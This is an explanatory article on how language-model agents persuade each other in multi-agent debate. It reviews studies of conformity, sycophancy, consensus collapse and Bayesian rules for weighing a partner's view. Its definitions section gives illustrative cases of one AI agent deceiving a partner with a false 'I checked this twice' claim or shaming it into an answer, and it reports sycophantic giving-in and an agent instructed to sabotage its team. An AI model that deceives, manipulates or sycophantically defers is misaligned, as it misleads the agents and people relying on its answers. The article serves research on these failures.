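# How AI agents learn to persuade and challenge each other toward correct answers, and when this becomes manipulation

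## What does it mean for AI agents to persuade each other toward a correct answer?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of writing. In what researchers usually call multi-agent debate, several of these models receive the same question and discuss it before settling on an answer. Each model is an agent that reads what the others wrote, writes its own message and gives an answer. The agents may be copies of one model or come from different companies. Much of the research uses problems with known solutions, such as school mathematics, logic puzzles and multiple-choice exams, so that researchers can check whether the discussion helped.

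Agents can help each other reach correct answers because they make different mistakes. If one agent has the right answer and its partner does not, it can show its partner the error. This works only if the first agent changes its partner's answer without giving up its own. However, an agent that argues well for a wrong answer can also talk its partner out of a right one.

### The discussion format

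Many later papers build on the debate format in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023). Each agent first answers alone. It then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning and is asked to update its own answer. This exchange repeats for a set number of rounds. Du and colleagues used three ChatGPT agents and two rounds, and they relied on instructions alone, without training the models for the task.

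Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, put the same procedure into notation. Write q for the question and s(t, i) for the solution that agent i gives at turn t. Then:

- s(1, i) depends on q alone;
- s(t+1, i) depends on q together with every solution that every agent has given up to turn t.

Each agent sees its own earlier answers next to its partners' answers. It has no separate channel for argument, so its written solution must also serve as its argument for that solution. With only one agent, the procedure is a model correcting its own work. Park and colleagues take a majority vote over the agents' answers after the last turn, while other designs require the agents to agree.

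The word "debate" can mislead here because it also describes a format in which each side defends a fixed position and a judge chooses between them. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes that purpose from discussion meant to improve a joint answer. In the format of Du and colleagues, agents have no assigned positions and may change their answers at any turn, and accepting a better argument counts as a success.

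### Four possible moves

An agent that faces disagreement can keep its answer, whether it is right or wrong. It can also switch from a wrong answer to the correct one (a wrong-to-right switch) or from the correct answer to a wrong one (a right-to-wrong switch).

Park and colleagues tracked how responses changed between turns when three agents running Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, worked on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before any special training, 58.6% of responses stayed right from the first turn to the second, 22.1% stayed wrong, 10.2% went from wrong to right, and 9.1% went from right to wrong. Almost one response in five therefore switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point. At the next turn, 4.9% of responses went from wrong to right and 9.9% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell.

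Whether an agent keeps or changes its answer depends heavily on which other agents agree with it. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, whatever the model. Agents that began in a wrong majority recovered in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% with GPT-5 mini, but in only 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the mixed teams. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that agents that start with the correct answer are most likely to abandon it when no other agent shares it, which is also when the team most needs them to persuade the others.

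### One hundred questions

The direction of persuasion matters more than the amount, as a small example shows. Suppose two agents answer 100 questions. Working alone, both are right on 45, exactly one is right on 35, and neither is right on 20. They then discuss the questions and resolve every disagreement. If the questions both got right stay right and the questions both got wrong stay wrong, their final score depends only on the 35 that one agent got right.

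| | Right agent prevails on 25 of 35 | Right agent prevails on 14 of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-to-right switches | 25 | 14 |
| Right-to-wrong switches | 10 | 21 |
| Switches on the 35 questions | 35 | 35 |
| Joint accuracy | 70% | 59% |
| False consensus | 30% | 41% |

Joint accuracy is the share of questions on which all agents end with the correct answer. False consensus is the share on which they all agree on a wrong one. If p is the fraction of the 35 questions on which the right agent prevails, joint accuracy is (45 + 35p)%, which ranges from 45% to 80%. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give 62.5% on average, the same as the agents' average accuracy before they talk.

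So at 59%, the pair did worse than its average member working alone, even though one agent persuaded the other 35 times, just as in the better case. Even 70% is not necessarily a good result. If one of the agents was right on 28 of those 35 questions, it would have scored 73% alone, three points higher than the pair scored after discussion.

In tests on real models, agents' reasoning can turn peers' right answers wrong about as often as it corrects wrong ones. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined five-agent discussions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and isolated the answer changes that depended on a peer's reasoning. It counted a change only if the agent kept its answer when asked to reflect alone, kept it again when shown only the peers' answers, and then adopted a peer's answer after reading the full reasoning. Of the 487 such changes, 146 (30%) went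 from wrong to right, 166 (34%) from right to wrong, and 175 (36%) from one wrong answer to another, which left the agent's score unchanged.

A fair test of debate must also compare it with methods that use the same amount of computation without discussion. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate with a simple vote among independent agents, using equal computation. Debate gained about one percentage point in two of the three models and a smaller, statistically inconclusive amount in the third. Unanimous wrong answers became more frequent in all three. This matters when people treat unanimity as confirmation, because agents that have read each other's work are no longer independent.

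### How training enters

One way developers can try to raise p in the example is to train the agents. A model first learns from a huge body of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. In a later stage called post-training, developers adjust the model toward particular behaviour, such as following instructions or, here, discussing well.

Reinforcement learning is one method of post-training. The model produces an output, some procedure gives it a numerical score called a reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers don't have to write the ideal message in advance, but the model learns whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what they intended.

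The reward often comes from a verifier, a program or model that scores how likely an answer is to be correct. Park and colleagues trained theirs to estimate the probability that a solution will end in the correct answer, given the question and the text so far. This estimate can be wrong for a solution that reads well.

Agents also need conversations to train on. *Collaborative Reasoner*, a training framework for agents that must agree on a joint answer, generates these through self-play, in which copies of the same model talk to each other. Co-training updates several agents together while they interact, so each learns with partners that are also changing. Park and colleagues support co-training, arguing that an agent has little reason to learn cooperation from a partner that never adapts.

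### Persuasion and the ways it goes wrong

Rewarding an agent for persuading its partner may teach it different habits than rewarding it for getting the answer right, so the kinds of influence need separate names. One arithmetic problem can illustrate them all: if a shop sells a shirt for $80 after taking 20% off, what was the original price? The correct answer is $100, but a tempting wrong answer is $96, which comes from adding 20% of $80 back on.

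Persuasion is any change in a partner's answer or confidence that an agent's message causes. Suppose two agents are asked what price comes to 80 after a 20% discount, and agent B answers 96. Agent A writes, "Take 20% off 96 and you get 76.80. Take 20% off 100 and you get 80." B replies, "That fits. It was 100." The definition is deliberately broad, so it would also cover a case in which B persuades A that the answer is 96.

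Persuasion does require an actual change of position, though, and friendly words are poor evidence of one. Qian had committees of models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, discuss 50 opinion questions under different instructions about tone. Members reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Yet members' final choices matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer for members to converge on, so these figures may not apply to mathematics. They do show that researchers have to record answers as well as tone.

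Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the partner's assessment of the reasons. Suppose B answers 96, and A writes, "Every competent model gets this one. Do you want to be the one that drags the team down?" B replies, "Sorry. 100, then." B now has the right answer but no reasoning to support it. A wrote nothing about shirts or discounts, so the same message could just as easily have pushed B from 100 to 96.

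An agent deceives its partner when it leads the partner to accept something the agent itself treats as false. Suppose agent A's own working ends in 100, but it tells agent B, "I checked this twice, and 96 is right," and B accepts 96. If A's working had come to 96, A would be mistaken but not deceptive. For a language model, "treats as false" needs an observable definition, such as contradicting the answer the same model gives when it works alone. A can also deceive B while arguing for the correct answer. If A invents an answer key to persuade B that the answer is 100, it deceives B about the key.

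Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, defines deception more narrowly. He counts convincing someone of a falsehood as deception, but not merely manipulating them into a false belief. On his account, an agent that shames its partner into answering 96 has manipulated it without deceiving it.

Over-persuasion moves a partner further than the evidence warrants, whether or not the persuader intends it. For example, agent B thinks a shop price is somewhat more likely to be 96 than 100. Agent A writes, "Shop prices are usually round, and 100 is rounder." B replies, "Then it is certainly 100." A's hint justifies a small shift toward 100, but B has jumped to certainty.

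Sycophancy is a weakness in the listener, who agrees with a partner because the partner holds a view, whatever the reasons for it. Suppose A has worked out 100 and B writes only, "I make it 96." A replies, "You're right, thanks for the correction," even though B offered no argument and applied no pressure. Much of the research on sycophancy concerns models that agree with human users, but the habit also matters among agents, and Du and colleagues found theirs "agreeable".

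### Why the definition of manipulation is disputed

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. The accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) fall into three rough groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses or undermines the target's reasoning. Others treat it as trickery; Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". A third group treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail. The trickery account has trouble explaining nagging, because a person who nags usually hides nothing.

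Writers on AI mostly use versions of the first idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's scrutiny. Both definitions are meant for human targets, and Klenk (2024) objects to both in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. Awareness doesn't rule out manipulation, since an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh baking may manipulate buyers who know what the agent is doing. People also rightly accept many claims without examining the argument when they have reason to think the source is reliable.

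The objection about trust applies to teams of agents. An agent that defers to a partner because of its better record has weighed a reason, even though it hasn't checked the partner's steps. A workable definition has to count evidence about the source as a reason, and distinguish deferring on such evidence from yielding to a confident tone.

Persuasion can be manipulative even when it leads to a true conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Massimo Renzo's view that a manipulator may get people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. Both statements are true, but his choice of wording decides the outcome. Gorin also argues that a doctor may use the same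 technique to help a severely depressed patient reach the decision that her own considered judgment supports.

Gorin goes further and claims that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments, for instance by presenting them purely to profit from what that person will then do. If this is correct, no definition based only on the target's reasoning will cover every case. Defining manipulation as a way around the partner's assessment leaves such cases out. This is acceptable for a team trying to reach correct answers, because a partner that accepts a sound argument on its merits has a reason to hold the answer, whatever the speaker's motive.

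Klenk focuses on how the speaker chooses its means. On his criterion, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. This requires no intention to trick, which suits AI systems, whose intentions are unclear or perhaps absent. We can ask what function a message serves instead of what the agent intends, and a trained agent's reward is an obvious source of evidence of that function. A drawback is that a valid proof could count as manipulative if the agent produced it only because proofs happen to work on its partner.

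Language models add a further difficulty because it is not obvious where they assess reasons. *Who Convinced Whom?* interrupted agents right after they had read their peers' messages, before they had written any reasoning of their own. The agents often gave the changed answer already. Replacing the messages with neutral filler text did not have this effect. A model processes a message while reading it, so the agents may have weighed the reasons without writing anything down. But the reasoning an agent writes after such a switch cannot, by itself, show that its peers' reasons persuaded it.

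## Why do agents without special training persuade and challenge each other badly?

Language models can argue fluently without training in discussion. Their main weakness is how they respond to arguments. An agent often abandons its answer when its partner disagrees, and the quality of the partner's reasons has too little effect on whether it does.

### How readily agents change their answers

In the simplest discussion, an agent receives one message from a partner that disagrees. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with seven open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The models had between 4 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. Two agents first labelled the same text independently and explained their labels. One agent then saw its partner's answer next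 to its own and labelled the text again. Each task allowed only two labels: positive or negative for the sentiment of a statement, yes or no for a commonsense question, and literal or sarcastic for a remark.

The researchers repeated each step ten times to measure how the probability of an answer changed. If an agent calls a remark sarcastic in one try out of ten, but in eight out of ten after reading a partner that calls it sarcastic, the probability of that answer has risen by 0.7. The influence score averages these changes and runs from 0, for no effect, to 1, for an agent that always switches. Most pairs scored above 0.5.

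Agents that answered consistently when working alone could still be swayed by other agents. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the same label in all ten tries for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet its average influence score as a listener on that task was 0.89. Developers would be badly wrong to take this model's consistency as a sign that it would hold to its answers when other agents disagreed.

Scores also depended more on the listener than on the speaker, varying about twice as much between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) as between speakers (0.10). When the two agents ran different models, larger speakers were not reliably more persuasive. In the Gemma and Llama families, the small model moved the large one at least as much as the reverse, although small Qwen models had little effect on large ones. A single dissenting agent running a small model can therefore overturn the answer of a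 much larger partner. In 7% to 15% of interactions, depending on the task, the listener instead shifted further toward its own label.

These scores measure any movement toward the partner, so they don't separate wrong-to-right switches from right-to-wrong ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured only right-to-wrong switches in *Disagreements in Reasoning*. They paired seven models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had one model in each pair argue for a fixed wrong answer to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They counted only questions that the listener had initially answered correctly. Listeners that were weaker at mathematics switched more often, while the speaker's ability made little difference.

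Some of these models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they answer. Turning it on made listeners harder to persuade. It cut the rate of persuasion by 7.82% on average when the speaker sent only its argument, and by 29.68% when the speaker also sent its thinking. The exact rates may be somewhat off, because the correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, and models are often biased toward particular letters.

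In Qian's committees, however, agents mostly kept their choices. One open model, Qwen3.8-27B, kept its chosen option under criticism but often lowered its rating of its own earlier argument from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". The committees' models are newer than most of those in the other experiments, and they discussed opinions instead of exam questions, so it is unclear which difference explains why they mostly kept their choices.

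### What makes a message persuasive

Agents respond to reasons to some extent. When Laustsen and colleagues swapped two agents' explanations, so that each model saw its own earlier reasoning as its partner's, both models gave more weight to the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B had written, regardless of which agent it was attributed to. Explanations could also make a model less easily swayed. When Qwen 2.5 72B faced Llama 3.3 70B, its influence score was 0.13 if it saw both explanations and 0.53 if it saw only the labels. The score was 0.76 when the researchers instead removed Qwen's own earlier answer.

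Reasoning can be persuasive without being good. Zhao and colleagues found that speakers succeeded 46.31% of the time with their argument alone and 65.78% when they attached their thinking. They conclude that logical coherence drives the gain, but most of it came from the length of the message, since meaningless padding of the same length raised the rate to 62.34%, about four-fifths of the full effect. Content also mattered, because attaching thinking from a different model lowered the rate to 32.42%.

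Agreement among several speakers influences agents even more. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, used 400 humanities questions from MMLU that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly and confidently on its own. They then showed it prepared messages from three other models that all argued for the same wrong answer, with no further exchange. The model switched to that answer on 75.75% of questions when the arguments were persuasive and on 30.25% when they were deliberately poor.

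The quality of the arguments clearly mattered, but so did being told that they agreed. When the researchers presented the persuasive arguments as anonymous viewpoints, the listener gave in on 35.75% of questions. Adding a final line to the same arguments, saying that all three viewpoints agreed, raised this to 81.00%. With four other models, the listener gave in on 80.25% of questions if all four were wrong, but on only 12.75% if one of them argued for the correct answer.

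In the three-model version, that one dissenter's mere assertion of the correct answer gave 80% to 90% of the protection that a full argument did. The listener was responding mainly to which answers its partners endorsed. Agreement among independent sources is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but a listener that relies on it this heavily will adopt a wrong answer when the group is unanimous.

### Three ways a team loses right answers

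In a longer discussion, these responses build on each other. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of one small model for three rounds, comparing teams that debated with teams whose members revised their own work alone. In both conditions, the team chose its answer by vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult exam subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

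| Model and task | Right-to-wrong switches, as a share of right answers | Wrong-to-right switches, as a share of wrong answers | Team accuracy after debate | Team accuracy after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
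| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower in all six comparisons, though the two differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. It also used two to three and a half times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In three of the six comparisons, agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they abandoned right ones. This does not show that discussion helped, because agents also correct errors when they revise alone.

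Bertalanič and Fortuna separate three causes of the losses.

**Conformity.** In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round at a rate of up to 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Seeing two peers produced nearly as much conformity as seeing nine. They call this sycophancy, but their measure counts every adoption of the majority answer, including adoptions for good reasons. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) uses the word only for agents that put harmony above the task, as when a debater drops a correct answer to match the others. *Too Polite to Disagree*, by Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), comes closer to this meaning by measuring how often an agent endorses a user's wrong claim when it privately disagrees. Kasprova and colleagues are concerned with teams, where other agents take this false agreement as evidence. Uncritical agreement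 can also delay consensus. *CONSENSAGENT*, by Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, reports that agents need additional rounds to agree when they reinforce each other's responses.

In **contextual fragility**, extra text disrupts an agent's reasoning without drawing it toward the group. Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers on GSM-Hard, yet agreement within the team fell from 55.2% when agents revised alone to 42.3% in debate. In another test, Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the peers' messages with reasoning about unrelated problems. Ministral's accuracy fell to 31.3%, compared with 48.3% alone. This supports the view that extra text was part of the problem. Qwen was more accurate with the unrelated reasoning (63.2%) than with its peers' arguments (58.8%).

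In **consensus collapse**, at least one agent has the correct answer, but the vote discards it. At least one agent in Ministral's teams produced the correct answer on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the teams chose it on only 20.7%. The same gap is less informative on multiple-choice questions, because ten agents guessing independently among four options would include the right one 94% of the time, and no method of discussion could reliably identify it.

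In the experiment, each agent also saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, about a hundred words, which may cut off a mathematical argument before its decisive step. The results show that short, unguided exchanges between copies of a small model are not worth the extra computation. They are weaker evidence about stronger models that can explain their reasoning at length.

Teams of different models also do badly because they tend to compromise between their members' answers. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents four rounds to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The agents were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two inexpensive models from 2024. One agent received the expert reasoning behind NASA's official ranking. The team's error was 78.7% larger than that agent's error alone, and 81.8% larger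 when the researchers told everyone which agent was the expert. The teams struggled more to use the expert's knowledge than to identify the expert.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. In one, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list and explained that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. Across the moon task and a second task about choosing a student president, teams that compromised more did worse relative to their expert, and teams that deferred more did better. These are correlations, and a third task showed no significant pattern. Rankings also lend themselves to averaging, unlike questions with a single numerical answer.

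### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Even without any of these faults, plain discussion might achieve little. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that under certain assumptions an agent's belief in the correct answer forms a martingale, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. For example, a gambler's money in a series of fair bets goes up and down, but no bet is expected to increase it.

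In this model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to its belief in that answer. After every round, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for each agent it saw giving that answer, including itself.

Suppose three identical agents each give weight 3 to the correct answer and weight 2 to a wrong one, so each gives the correct answer a probability of 3/5. They all answer, read the three answers, and add 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. If c of the three answers are correct, each agent's new probability for the correct answer is (3 + c)/8.

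| Correct answers seen (c) | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |

Multiplying each new belief by its probability and adding the results gives 0.024 + 0.144 + 0.270 + 0.162 = 0.600. The agents' beliefs change during the round, but on average they get no closer to the truth.

Let a be an agent's weight on the correct answer, S its total weight, and p = a/S its belief in the correct answer. An agent that sees n answers expects np of them to be correct, so its expected new belief is (a + np)/(S + n). Since a = pS, this equals p(S + n)/(S + n) = p, its current belief.

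Voting does better in the same example. A majority vote on the first answers is right whenever at least two are correct, which happens with probability 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648. If the agents discuss for one round, answer again and then vote, the probability falls slightly to 0.642, because all three have updated on the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

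- Agents treat each answer they see as one equal unit of evidence. The arguments have no effect of their own.
- The average belief of the agents that an agent sees equals its own belief. This holds when identical agents all see each other, for example, but it can fail when one agent knows more than the rest.
- Agents draw their answers at random in proportion to their beliefs.

The first assumption matters most because if correct arguments were systematically more convincing than wrong ones, correct answers would gain more than their share of weight and discussion would improve beliefs on average. The theorem covers the case where correct arguments have no such advantage. Whether they have one among real models has to be tested experimentally.

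Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven sets of questions, for two, three or five rounds. The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts. Voting without discussion averaged 76.9% accuracy for Qwen and 72.4% for Llama, compared with 73.8% and 69.3% after two rounds of debate. But on 100 random arithmetic problems, Qwen's team scored 67% after three rounds of debate, compared with 81.4% for a single agent and 99% for a vote. The messages probably did harm in that case, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

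The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to make agents keep correct answers more often than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an idealized version in which an agent that reached the correct answer could never change it. Qwen's average accuracy with five rounds of debate was then 82.9%, up from about 71%. Because this method requires knowing the answers in advance, the result is an upper limit and the method can't be used in practice. Some ways of training agents together try to create the same bias toward correct answers.

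### Does training on human approval cause the giving-in?

The usual explanation for why agents give in is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies people prefer. People tend to like agreement, so the model may learn to agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute conformity partly to this training. Pappu and colleagues suspect that it causes the compromises in the teams they studied, but they did not test this.

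Kumarappan and Mujoo compared how often models give in to pressure from other agents before and after developers train them to follow instructions. They tested base models, which have had no post-training, and the further-trained versions from four model families, with three ways of presenting the other agents' messages. They kept only questions that both versions answered correctly without pressure. The base model gave in at least as often as the further-trained version in 10 of the 12 comparisons. When the messages appeared as the model's own earlier turns, Qwen's base model gave in 92.0% of the time, compared with 37.9% after further training.

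RLHF therefore cannot be the original source of the weakness, but it could still make the weakness worse. These models' further training includes both imitation of good answers and RLHF, and the comparison measures their combined effect. Imitation might reduce the weakness while RLHF partly restores it. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a theoretical result by Shapira and colleagues (2026) that RLHF amplifies a tendency already present in the base model.

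Base models may also give in to other agents simply because they predict how text continues, without any tendency to please or defer. In ordinary writing, a passage in which three experts agree on an answer usually goes on to state that answer.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also looked for where the answer changes within the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on the same question with and without the other agents' messages, then copied the internal state at one layer from the run without messages into the run with them. If the copy restores the correct answer, the change must have occurred before that point. Copying at layers 10 to 12 had no effect. Copying began to restore the answer at layer 14, and from layer 18 onward it recovered about 97% of the lost probability. The change therefore happens in the middle of the network, between layers 14 and 18. It depends on attention, the part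 of each layer that draws in information from elsewhere in the text.

This agrees with the finding in *Who Convinced Whom?* that agents often have a changed answer before they write any reasoning. It also suggests a limit on the high rates of giving in, because the model in the main experiment had to name an answer immediately, without working through the problem. Thinking mode made listeners more resistant in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so the model might not make some of these switches if it could reason first.

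When Kumarappan and Mujoo reset the internal features that had changed most under group pressure, the probability of the group's wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the rest went to the other wrong options. They take this as evidence that group pressure mainly suppresses the features that support normal reasoning, and that the model has no dedicated circuit for conformity.

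### Where discussion does help

Debate did improve results in several of the same studies. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Llama's average rose from 62.0% with a single agent to 69.3% with debate, although much of that gain came from the vote at the end. Debate occasionally beat voting alone, too. On professional medicine questions, agents with different assigned roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate, compared with 82.4% for a vote.

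Discussion seems to help more when the task is hard and the agents differ. Laustsen and colleagues found that it improved performance most on sarcasm, their hardest task, and generally lowered it on sentiment, where agents had less to gain from discussion. Pairs of different models did better than pairs of the same model, and small models gained more from large ones than large ones did from small ones.

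The tendency to compromise can also protect a team from sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others, and the team's performance hardly suffered. A dissenter that can change a single partner's answer has much less influence on a group that averages its members' views.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models, drawn from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of a demanding standard, a team that always chooses a correct member when it has one. Teams left to themselves were within two points of the best single model on four of the five benchmarks and 10.5 points behind it on the fifth, MATH-500. When the researchers, who had seen the results, told a team which member was the expert on each problem, it beat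 the best single model on four of the five, for example by 83% to 78% on graduate-level science questions. In these cases the agents could use a member's better knowledge, but only after they were told who had it.

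## When should an agent hold its ground, and when should it give way?

Untrained agents respond too much to the length of a message and the number of partners who support it. Probability theory describes how far a partner's opinion would move an agent that reasoned perfectly, which gives researchers a standard to compare a trained agent's behaviour with.

### Combining two agents' confidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers, X and Y. Agent A gives X a probability of 70%, while its partner B gives Y 80% and X 20%. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. A's odds for X are 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and B's are 0.2/0.8, or 1/4.

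Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, an agent multiplies its odds by the likelihood ratio of any new evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if X is correct, divided by the probability of seeing it if Y is correct. Write O₀ for the odds before either agent has evidence, and L_A and L_B for the two agents' likelihood ratios. Then:

- working alone, A has odds O_A = O₀ × L_A, and B has odds O_B = O₀ × L_B;
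- someone with both agents' evidence has odds O₀ × L_A × L_B, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent once we fix the correct answer;
- substituting the first line into the second gives O_A × O_B / O₀;
- if X and Y were equally likely at the start, O₀ is 1 and the combined odds are O_A × O_B.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an agent can add its partner's log-odds to its own. Here the sum is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, and a negative sum favours Y. In ordinary odds, 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, which makes X 37% likely and Y 63%, so A should yield. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) derives the same rule for any number of language-model agents.

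The answer changes if B is overconfident. If B is right only 60% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, A should treat that confidence as 60%.

| B's message | How often B is right | Combined odds for X | Probability of X | What A should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, 80% | 80% | 7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12 | 37% | Yield |
| Y, 80% | 60% | 7/3 × 2/3 = 14/9 | 61% | Hold and challenge |
| X, 80% | 80% | 7/3 × 4 = 28/3 | 90% | Keep X, with more confidence |

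If there are two possible answers and both start out equally likely, A should side with whichever agent is more often right when it states that level of confidence. Even if A keeps its answer, B's disagreement should lower A's confidence from 70% to 61%.

In the last row, A ends up more confident than either agent was alone. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends this result, which it calls synergy. In an example it takes from the philosopher David Christensen, two doctors independently work out a drug dose and are 97% and 96% confident in the same figure. Averaging would make the first doctor less sure after hearing a colleague agree, while multiplying the odds gives 99.9%. Averaging also depends on the order of conversations. Someone at 30% who meets a partner at 50% and then one at 80% ends at 60%, but meeting them in the reverse order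 leads to 52.5%. Multiplying the odds gives 63% in either order.

Easwaran and colleagues also describe a long debate among philosophers about what a person should do when an equally capable person disagrees. "Steadfast" views allow them to keep their belief, while "conciliatory" views require them to move toward the other person's. Neither works as a fixed habit in the table, where A should yield in one case and hold in the other, although B sends the same message in both.

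### When a partner's opinion adds little

When both agents work on the same mathematics problem, each agent's evidence is its own working. That evidence is independent if the agents don't tend to make mistakes in the same places. If they do, or if they looked up the same source, the simple sum counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose A and B both give X 70% because both read the same encyclopedia entry. Multiplying their odds gives 84%, but this counts the entry twice, so the right figure is still 70%. Chu and Shen's general formula corrects for this by subtracting the log-odds that the shared information supports by itself, once for each agent after the first. If B instead gives Y 80% after reading the same entry, at least one of them has probably misread it. That is a good reason to reread the entry, but B's disagreement adds no new fact about X or Y.

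The error grows with the size of the group. If three partners independently give Y 80%, A should move to 96% for Y. If all three copied from one web page, A should move only to 63%. Kumarappan and Mujoo told the listener that three viewpoints agreed, but the listener had no information about whether they were independent or came from the same source.

Repetition works the same way. If B says "Y, 80%" again in the next round without a new reason, A should stay at 63%. If A counted the message a second time, it would reach 87% and be over-persuaded, even though B said nothing false.

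### The agreement theorem

Rational agents that trust each other should reach full agreement, not just move closer together. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

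The proof starts with all the situations that the common knowledge leaves open. A's private evidence may differ from one to the next, but A's probability for the event is the same in all of them, say 70%. The event's probability across all these situations is an average of A's figures, so it is also 70%. By the same argument, B's figure must equal that probability too, so the two figures can't differ.

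Aumann illustrates the process with a coin whose bias could be anything. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees heads and the other tails. The one who saw heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2. If they might have tossed several times, the numbers are harder to interpret, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. They may then need more exchanges, but the theorem implies that they continue until they agree.

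Aumann's agreement theorem assumes that both sides share a prior, report honestly, trust each other's reports, and update their beliefs without error. People who respect each other still disagree, and Aumann suggests this may be because they suspect each other of systematic bias. Two language models have no obvious common prior, and they often update badly.

Later work relaxes these conditions. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson showed that two ideal agents can, with high probability, bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replaced perfect rationality with conversation calibration, a condition that ordinary learning algorithms can meet. It requires that when B has just said 80% and A replies with 60%, the event happens 60% of the time,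 and that A's number matches the event's frequency in the same way for every other pair of numbers.

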